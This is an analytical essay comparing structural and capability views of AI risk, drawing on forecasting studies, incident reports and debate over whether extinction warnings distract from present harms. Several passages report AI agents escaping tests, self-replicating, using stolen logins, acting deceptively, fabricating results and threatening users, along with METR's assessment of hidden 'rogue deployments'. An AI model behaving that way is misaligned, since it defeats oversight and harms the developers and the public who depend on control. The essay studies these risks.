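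Sabotage might not delay dangerous capabilities by much either. If a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run postpones them by only a few days, wrecking a single run may not postpone them much longer. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to destroy much of the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which comes close to an act of war. The threat could still deter a government that cares about its data centres, but mainly because the response could escalate out of control.

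Treating AI as a security matter also makes it hard for outsiders to judge a government's motives. In September 2026 the London think tank Chatham House warned against using AI safety as a cover for rivalry. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay shows that a proposal to slow down, even a sincere one, can look like a tactic when it comes with a request for tighter chip controls. Outsiders can at least check whether a government accepts the same limits on its own companies that it demands of others. Inspections of data centres in both countries would meet that test, but export controls restrict only the other side, so Beijing has little reason to regard them as a safety measure, even if they are wise.

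## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Rivalry between states could lead to a war, a lasting tyranny or a takeover by AI. After any of these, people on both sides of the debate could claim to have seen it coming. To make the structural view and the capability view testable, their supporters have to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

### Two counterfactual questions

One way to start is to ask each side how much of the severe harm it expects from AI by 2035 would still happen if frontier models stopped improving today, and how much would still happen if the great powers cooperated fully. Both sides would need to agree on what counts as severe, for instance any event in which AI plays an essential part and more than 10,000 people die.

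If the structural view is right, most of the harm should continue after a freeze, because armies and police forces could go on adopting existing models. If the capability view is right, a freeze should prevent most of the harm, but cooperation should help less, since friendly governments can still lose control of a superintelligence.

The question about cooperation has to assume that AI improves as fast as it otherwise would. Otherwise, cooperating governments might agree to stop building the most dangerous models, and then even a firm believer in the capability view would expect little harm. The freeze also has to be limited to stopping developers from going beyond today's best models, so those behind could still catch up. Because downloadable models lag behind closed ones, hackers would still get better tools for a while.

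The two answers don't have to add up to 100%, and people who give unusual pairs of answers may not fit either view:

| Harm that remains after a freeze | Harm that remains with full cooperation | What the person probably fears |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Rival states that misuse or misjudge the AI they already have |
| 20% | 80% | Future systems that escape control even without a race |
| 20% | 20% | Future systems that escape control because of a race |
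| 80% | 80% | Criminals with today's models, or governments that use them against their own citizens |

A person who answers 20% to both questions thinks the harm requires both rivalry and new capabilities, so preventing either would prevent most of it. That person has little reason to take a side. The last row shows that the question about cooperation tests only the part of the structural view that concerns conflict between states. Domestic surveillance is also a central worry of that view, but a government could watch its own citizens while cooperating with every other great power.

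### How far should one event change a belief?

An event is evidence for one view over the other if it was more likely under that view. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the event's probability if the first view is right by its probability if the second is right. Multiplying a person's earlier odds for the first view over the second by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after the event.

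Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely to be right, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then a chatbot's error nearly causes a clash between two navies, as in the case of the Chinese ship. The chance of such a near miss was perhaps 0.30 if the structural view is right and 0.25 if the capability view is right. The second figure is almost as high because people who fear superintelligence also expect hurried officials to trust chatbots too much. The odds become 0.30 / 0.25, or 1.2 to 1, in favor of the structural view, and the person's belief in it rises from 50% to about 55%.

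Suppose an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory and keeps running for months while its developers try to shut it down. If the chance of this happening by 2030 was 0.20 on the capability view and 0.02 on the structural view, the ratio is 10. The same person, starting again from even odds, should give the capability view a probability of about 91%. It would take 13 independent near misses, each with a ratio of 1.2, to move someone that far towards the structural view. Real near misses are often not independent, because one careless military command using a bad chatbot can have several.

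If no system escapes by 2030, that would only slightly favour the structural view. The probability of no escape was 0.98 on the structural view and 0.80 on the capability view, a ratio of about 1.2. So a dramatic event can be strong evidence for a view even when its absence is only weak evidence against it.

All these probabilities are invented, and in practice the two sides would argue about them. They would also need to settle them before the event, because afterwards almost anything can seem to fit. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on the Hugging Face incident on 30 September 2026, speakers reached different conclusions without needing to dispute the facts. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers shouldn't simply be liable for the damage: "if you break it, you pay for it."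 In that remark, he treated the incident as a case for ordinary liability law. Kokotajlo, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), treated it as a preview of a much larger danger. He described the attackers as a swarm of about a thousand agents and warned that companies that automate AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger. The senators also disagreed about whether slowing down would hand China the lead.

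The ratio also compares only two views. Ten uneventful years might leave their relative odds unchanged while making a third view more likely, that AI is less dangerous than either side believes.

### What does each view predict?

If institutions are the main problem, severe incidents should often involve old or cheap models, since a poor model can do great harm when an official trusts it. The worst incidents should involve only the newest models if the main problem is new capabilities. The Hugging Face incident fits the capability view on this test. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published in August by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes the agents involved as OpenAI's most powerful models. They roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services.

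The case of the Chinese ship would support the structural view more strongly if the analyst turned out to have used an old chatbot.

Companies also test their newest models hardest and give them the most freedom, so most reported incidents would involve those models even if older ones behaved just as badly. A fairer test would put an older model in the same environment with the same permissions. If the older model also broke out, OpenAI's precautions would look like the main problem. If it tried and failed, the newer model's abilities explain why it broke out.

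The timing of harm could also help tell the two views apart. On the structural view, harm should grow as institutions use AI more and relations between states get worse, while on the capability view it should jump when models reach a new level of ability. Investigators would need to know how much people use AI as well as how often it goes wrong. If an army's queries rise from one million a year to four million and its serious errors rise from 10 to 40, the error rate hasn't changed, and increased use explains the extra errors. If errors rise that much in a year when the number of queries stays the same and a new model arrives, the model is a more likely cause.

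Most published incident counts don't include the number of tasks the agents performed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or made up results. This shows that the July incidents were not unique, but without the number of tasks, nobody can say whether such behaviour is becoming more common per task.

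*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discusses three incidents that involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and became public within a few weeks. It raises the question of whether the leading laboratories had crossed a shared capability threshold. If they had, we would expect similar failures at both companies at about the same time. But one scandal can also lead other companies to search their records and disclose what they find, so the dates of the incidents are better evidence than the dates they became public.

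Another test is whether agreements between states reduce incidents while AI's abilities stay the same. On the structural view, a hotline should prevent some incidents because an officer can ask about a suspicious ship before anyone boards it. It would do much less about an AI system that ignores both governments. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, and dangerous encounters became less common even though the ships were as powerful as before. Relations also improved around that time, so the rules may explain only part of the decline. There seem to be no comparable figures for military AI. The promise that Biden and Xi made about nuclear launches can't be tested this way, because it concerns something that has never happened.

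Both views predict harm that no person intended, so such harm alone does not tell them apart. Structural risk can arise without any misuse, and nobody wanted a false report about nuclear parts. A more informative test is whether an AI system made a mistake or took a series of purposeful steps that nobody had authorized. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation. Such cases support one premise of the capability view, that AI can pursue harmful means on its own. They are weaker evidence about which danger is worse, because the damage so far has been small.

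| Observation | Structural view | Capability view | Does it help to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm from an old or cheap model | Often | Rarely | Yes |
| Severe harm that only the newest models could do | Rarely | Often | Yes |
| More harm per use in a political crisis, with the same models | Yes | Little change | Yes |
| More harm per use as soon as a more capable model arrives | Little change | Yes | Yes, if reporting stays the same |
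| Fewer incidents after a hotline opens, with the same models | Yes | Little change | Yes |
| Purposeful harm that nobody authorized | Mostly minor | Increasingly severe | Only if the harm is severe |
| Harm from an honest mistake | Yes | Yes | No, both predict it |
| More hacking with the help of AI | Yes | Yes | No, both predict it |
| Higher scores on tests of ability | Yes | Yes | No, both predict it |
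| Companies and states that race one another | Yes | Yes | No, both predict it |

Much of the news people cite in this debate belongs in the last four rows. For example, a record test score makes the danger that the capability view describes look nearer. But someone who holds the structural view can expect the same score and worry about which army will buy the model.

We would also learn less from a missed forecast than it might seem. Kokotajlo told the Senate that he saw about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, though he has since come to expect it sooner. If 2028 ends without it, a forecaster who gave it only a 10% chance will look better, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. An observer who had trusted the two equally should then put the chance that Kokotajlo is the better guide at about 36% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9)). That would be a real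 setback for his timetable, but automated research might still arrive in 2032 and be just as dangerous.

### Why does the absence of catastrophe prove so little?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and there has been no AI catastrophe in the four years since. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. At 53% a year, that is 0.47⁴, or just under 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record therefore rules out only annual probabilities above about 53%, and hardly anyone has proposed a risk that high.

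Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is equal to about 1% a year if the risk stays constant. On that estimate, the chance of four years without extinction was 96%, compared with 100% for someone who thought extinction impossible. That ratio of 1.04 would move a neutral observer from 50% to 51% confidence that extinction is impossible. Ruling out an annual risk of 1% with 95% confidence would take almost 300 years without extinction.

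The calculation also favors the optimists by assuming that the risk was the same every year. If the risk started at 1% and doubled each year, there was still about an 86% chance of getting through all four years, but the risk in the fifth would be 16%. On the capability view, the risk should have grown roughly like this, because the chatbots of 2023 were too weak to do much harm. Their record is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026.

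A record without disasters also does little to refute the structural view. If AI adds a 2% chance of a major war each year, there is still a 92% chance that it causes none in four years.

Near misses are more useful evidence than wars because there are more of them. If armies have three serious AI near misses a year and one in 50 would lead to war, the annual chance of war is about 6%. Over four years an investigator could count 12 near misses, though there would be a 78% chance that none had led to war. The one-in-50 figure would have to come from older crises and would be uncertain. Still, governments would learn far more from counting near misses than from the absence of a war, and they could start counting now. Secrecy is one obstacle, since the public knows about the Chinese ship only because four people spoke to CNN.

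On the capability view, failed attempts by AI systems to escape or gain power would be the equivalent of near misses. A rise in their number would be alarming, but a fall would be harder to interpret because the systems may only be pretending to behave well.

### What happened when the two camps argued for eight weeks?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (March 2024), describes the study, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the other two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other members of the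 effective altruism community.

The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

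Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Timing explains more of it. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the human population, and the concerned group gave 40%. The two groups therefore do disagree about whether the danger is distant or present, but mostly about when to fear AI rather than whether to fear it.

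The study counted only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years as existential catastrophes. A permanent worldwide tyranny or a future in which people live comfortably but have no power would not count. The 0.12% figure therefore leaves out some of the outcomes that people who hold the structural view fear most.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants how their estimates would change if certain events happened by 2030. Some of these events resemble a freeze in capability or cooperation between the great powers:

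| Event by 2030 | Concerned group: risk if it happens | Concerned group: risk if it doesn't | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States enforce a pause in AI development for at least six months | 9% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Company investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 10% | 26% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| An AI safety body includes the United States and China | 17% | 22% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
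| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

The concerned participants expected the risk to fall by more than half if AI development slowed, which is unsurprising for people close to the capability view. But they also expected a war between major powers to double the risk. Even the people who most fear misaligned AI seem to think its danger depends heavily on politics.

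These figures don't measure causal effects, however. A six-month pause could hardly cut the risk for the rest of the century by more than half. The participants probably reasoned that governments able to enforce a pause would also handle later dangers well, and Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of them answered on that basis. The figures also concern existential catastrophe by 2100, not severe harm by 2035, so they are only a rough guide to the two counterfactual questions.

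### The question that divided them most

The participants proposed dozens of events that might bring the two sides closer together. The strongest was METR, or a similar group, concluding before the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. In 49 of the 121 pairs, learning whether this had happened would reduce the disagreement more than the answer to any other question. The next best question ranked first in only seven.

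The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR would find all three abilities, and the median sceptic gave 1%. If METR did find them, the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. This implies that they consider the finding about ten times as likely if AI is on course to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. Evidence of that strength would move an undecided person from 50% to 91%, but the sceptics would reach only about 1% because they started so low.

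The concerned participants would hardly change their estimate, partly because the finding would suggest both that dangerous AI was arriving sooner and that testers could detect dangerous abilities in time. If METR found nothing by 2030, their estimate would fall to about 23%. Overall, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement, mostly because the concerned group would worry less if METR found nothing.

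Each group said it would learn a lot if its own peers changed their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. So part of the disagreement is about whom to trust, which another test of AI models can't settle.

In a discussion of the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested why the concerned group relies more on long theoretical arguments. Its members predict a break with history, so they have to explain why history is a poor guide, while a sceptic only has to say that nothing like this has happened before. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably too weak if it doesn't persuade good forecasters. The second reader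 has a point, but it would be more convincing if those forecasters had predicted AI well.

### How does that question stand now?

METR has not found all three abilities, but models have come much closer to them since 2023. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete important steps of self-replication. For example, they could not pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models had replicated themselves in tests. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), published in June, still described agents as incapable of fully autonomous replication with publicly available techniques, but it relied on 2025 work by the UK AI Security Institute.

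METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the most direct answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning to find out whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's judgement that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

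METR admitted that any company could have left the project without the public knowing, which is a weakness of voluntary inspections. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

In July the agents that attacked Hugging Face entered other services with logins they had found, which is a simple way to acquire resources. Nothing published about the incident suggests that they could have resisted a serious attempt to switch them off. We therefore have some evidence for replication and for acquiring resources, but much less for avoiding deactivation. With four years left before the deadline, the sceptics' 1% now looks far too low, and even the concerned group's 25% may be too low.

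Evidence that an AI system can survive on stolen computers would count against the view that AI can't become dangerous, but it wouldn't refute the structural view. Someone could accept that evidence and still think a war over Taiwan is more likely to kill millions of people.

### Do better forecasters worry less?

One way to settle the matter might be to trust whichever side predicts better. In 2022, before the eight-week debate, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

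Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI progress, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Many of the people who were least worried about AI in the long run were therefore especially slow to expect its progress.

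But over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts were further off about green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend.

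The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a good record is little help in choosing between an estimate of 0.1% and one of 20%. This isn't very surprising, since predicting a test score takes different knowledge from predicting whether people will keep control of AI. The results do give a reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress, which weakens the sceptics' date of 2450 but not their argument that killing everyone is hard.

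More of the forecasting questions can be answered in 2030, including whether Bostrom has declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Do experts disagree because some of them haven't read the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may become uncontrollable and will develop drives such as self-preservation.

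Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

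The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

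Field also tested the explanation by having some respondents read a short warning about AI, such as an essay by Russell, and others an ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect on their beliefs. A few minutes of reading can't replace years of study, but the eight-week debate, in which people put in dozens of hours, had much the same result.

Better information can resolve only some kinds of disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Whether a model can replicate itself is a factual matter, and whether a hotline prevents clashes is a causal one. But if two people define existential catastrophe differently, with only one of them counting a permanent tyranny, they could agree on every forecast and still give different estimates of existential risk.

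Field's two clusters also don't match the structural and capability views. Someone who holds the structural view can believe that AI will always be a tool and still fear a catastrophe, because armies and secret police use tools. At least one respondent thought this way, and said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". None of the nine statements Field asked people to rate mentions states, armies or rivalry. Researchers could tell this respondent apart from someone who thinks AI is safe by asking the same experts how much harm would remain if AI capability stopped advancing, and how much would remain under full cooperation.

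## Does preparing for future danger take attention from present harm?

Since 2023, when many leading researchers began to warn publicly that AI could cause human extinction, critics have complained that these warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. The complaint combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harm, that it draws money and legislation away from addressing that harm, and that it helps AI companies escape regulation.

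"Present harm" in this dispute usually means bias, misinformation and lost jobs. People who hold the structural view worry more about war and state power. The available tests hardly cover those concerns, so the results are only indirect evidence about that view.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines about AI catastrophe, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real articles and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that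 the groups would differ only in what they read about.

The catastrophe headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could easily be chance. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

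In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale of how much they would matter if they happened. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third experiment found a change of +0.11, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment, which was therefore probably a fluke.

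The participants answered immediately after reading a few headlines once, whereas critics worry about the effects of years of coverage. The rating scale also let participants express concern about every risk, while campaigners and legislators have to choose which ones to work on.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was most and which was least likely to move them to act, for instance by signing a petition. Of the six themes tested, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

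Trippenbach and Scala work for a foundation that wants the public to demand AI regulation, so they are not neutral about strategy. Their data also predate Coxon's posts of September 2026. Still, the least persuasive of six themes seems unlikely to have crowded out the others. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that people who fear a catastrophe campaign on jobs and children instead, which would move attention toward present harm, the opposite of what critics fear.

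### Money and laws

Richards and colleagues, who called the threat of extinction hypothetical, explained how focusing on it might divert attention from present harm. Institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. But a focus on extinction might instead draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, and alarm about one danger of a technology can make people more alert to its other dangers.

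Five kinds of evidence from 2023 bear on which of these happened. The first is legislation and policy. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most capable models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had warned that existential fears could divert resources, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The international summit at Bletchley Park in November, however, devoted three of its four discussions of risk to subjects related to existential danger. Its British organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

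Google searches are the second kind. Searches for critics such as Buolamwini and for their organisations mostly held steady or grew during and after the wave of coverage of extinction risk. In a regression that controls for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other associations were too small to distinguish from zero, and events left out of the regression could explain any of these results.

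Third, critics who focus on present harm gained Twitter followers faster during the same period. Fourth, they continued to raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

A comparison with environmentalism could support either side. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths, yet climate change gets far more international attention. But rich countries had largely brought air pollution under control before they began to worry about climate change, so that worry didn't stop them from dealing with air pollution.

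None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction, and grants for work on present harm might have grown even faster. But later events give the diversion claim little further support. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed measures against both present and future dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

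The best evidence that preparing for future danger takes attention from present harm concerns who advises governments. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The money was diverted only if the donor would otherwise have spent it on present harm, and a foundation that worries about catastrophes might well have spent it on pandemics. But the senator's time is limited, so attention to future danger may leave him less time for present harm.

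A survey of the public would miss any effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, and think Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves those effects open. Suppose a new government institute has 100 researchers and assigns 80 of them to biological weapons and loss of control. Voters may care about biased hiring software as much as before, but only 20 researchers are left to study it and everything else. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" of this kind between the harms that researchers have documented and the mainly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker found something similar in military AI, where rules for the most powerful models did nothing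 about mediocre ones that choose targets. Measuring the gap properly would require counting staff, budgets and inspections over several years.

### Companies' interests

Müller and Spielkamp argue that the fear of superintelligence suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. Those profits are safe as long as AI stays under control, and nobody will care about them if it doesn't. They add that companies can look responsible by paying for safety research while avoiding accountability for the harm they do now.

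Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the popular version of this argument, in which talk of extinction supposedly attracts investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. They asked whether each effect had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm.

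The success of ChatGPT explains better than fear does why investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Executives have a lot of influence over policy, but executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually had it too, and have used it to play dangers down. There is little sign that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped them from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise its product as dangerous would have little reason to impose such terms. In California, Newsom did the opposite of what the argument predicts politicians will do.

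OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill he vetoed. If they wanted lawmakers to concentrate on future catastrophes, they should have welcomed it. Their opposition weakens the argument that they did but doesn't refute it, because a company might like vague talk of future danger and still dislike any binding law.

Most of Swoboda and colleagues' evidence consists of single examples like these, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. A company's motives are weak evidence about the danger, though. A firm that sells flood barriers profits from flood warnings, but the warnings may still be accurate.

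### How much proof should a large danger need?

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch object to one way of calculating long-term risk, though they don't dismiss the risk itself. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. Müller and Spielkamp would start from human rights and democratic control, using tools such as formal assessments of how an AI system affects people's rights. They also think that rights violations could lead to catastrophe indirectly, by eroding democracies and leaving them unable to cooperate against larger threats.

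Their objection is a good one against anyone who counts trillions of future people. But the case for preparing doesn't depend on counting them. Even a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone alive today would justify a large, though not unlimited, effort.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A hospital emergency department accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

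Price concludes that people who want to set aside existential risk from AI carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to take it seriously. This is a convincing argument for investigating the danger and funding research, but a weaker one for any particular law, since a law can be expensive or fail to work. The principle also applies to the structural view, because even a small chance that a false intelligence report could start a nuclear war is reason to take that risk seriously.

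Price wants one community to deal with both kinds of risk. He argues that the same institutions will have to regulate both, and that decisions about today's AI limit what people can do about later systems. Müller and Spielkamp agree that the two kinds of work could inform each other, but say this fails when one side treats its own concern as categorically more important. Their criticism applies to some longtermists, but one can accept Price's principle without ranking the two.

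### Can fear of a rival crowd out safety work?

Treating AI as a contest with China can also divert attention, sometimes from both present and future dangers. When Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, he worried that it could hold back California's companies in a competitive global market. Hegseth promised to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI out of the same concern, only a few months before the false report about the Chinese ship.

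Britain is a clearer case. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and during one of these tests Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. So the emphasis on security took attention from some present harms while protecting work that matters under the capability view.

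This framing differs from the structural view, though both concern geopolitics. A minister who wants to beat China sees safety rules as a handicap, while a scholar who fears the race sees the race itself as the danger. Researchers could usefully repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with headlines about Chinese progress, then ask people whether they still support safety tests that slow companies down.

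### Which work should come early?

Even if attention to future danger takes nothing from present victims, some of the preparation might be premature. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Toby Ord calls the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what shape it will take, so early researchers may work on the wrong problem. He thought specific research done at that time could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

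Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. Ord lists correcting the direction of a field, acquiring skills or influence, and recruiting people who will recruit others. An hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding more people at the last moment won't help much.

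In 2014 Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which was 26 years away. By March 2026 his own median forecast for AI that transforms the world was 2038, 12 years away. These are different people's forecasts of slightly different events. But the nearsightedness must have lessened, because researchers can now study systems that break into other companies' networks.

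Ord's newer essay, *Broad Timelines*, warns against planning around any single date. Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years and argues that the disagreement among experts justifies a range about that wide. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only crude responses will be left.

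A wide range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI also gives people a reason to start slow projects. In the same essay, Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Forecasters who expect superhuman AI by 2028 would value it far less. Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI safety may be planning too heavily around one.

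### Should governments wait for evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this problem as governments face it the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, governments may hold back innovation with rules that don't work if they act early, or may act too late if they wait. The report doesn't recommend a policy.

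Opponents of the California bill that Newsom vetoed asked for more evidence first. A group of members of Congress wrote to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring strong evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from being produced. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn from it. Harms that are new or hard to measure also leave less evidence than familiar ones.

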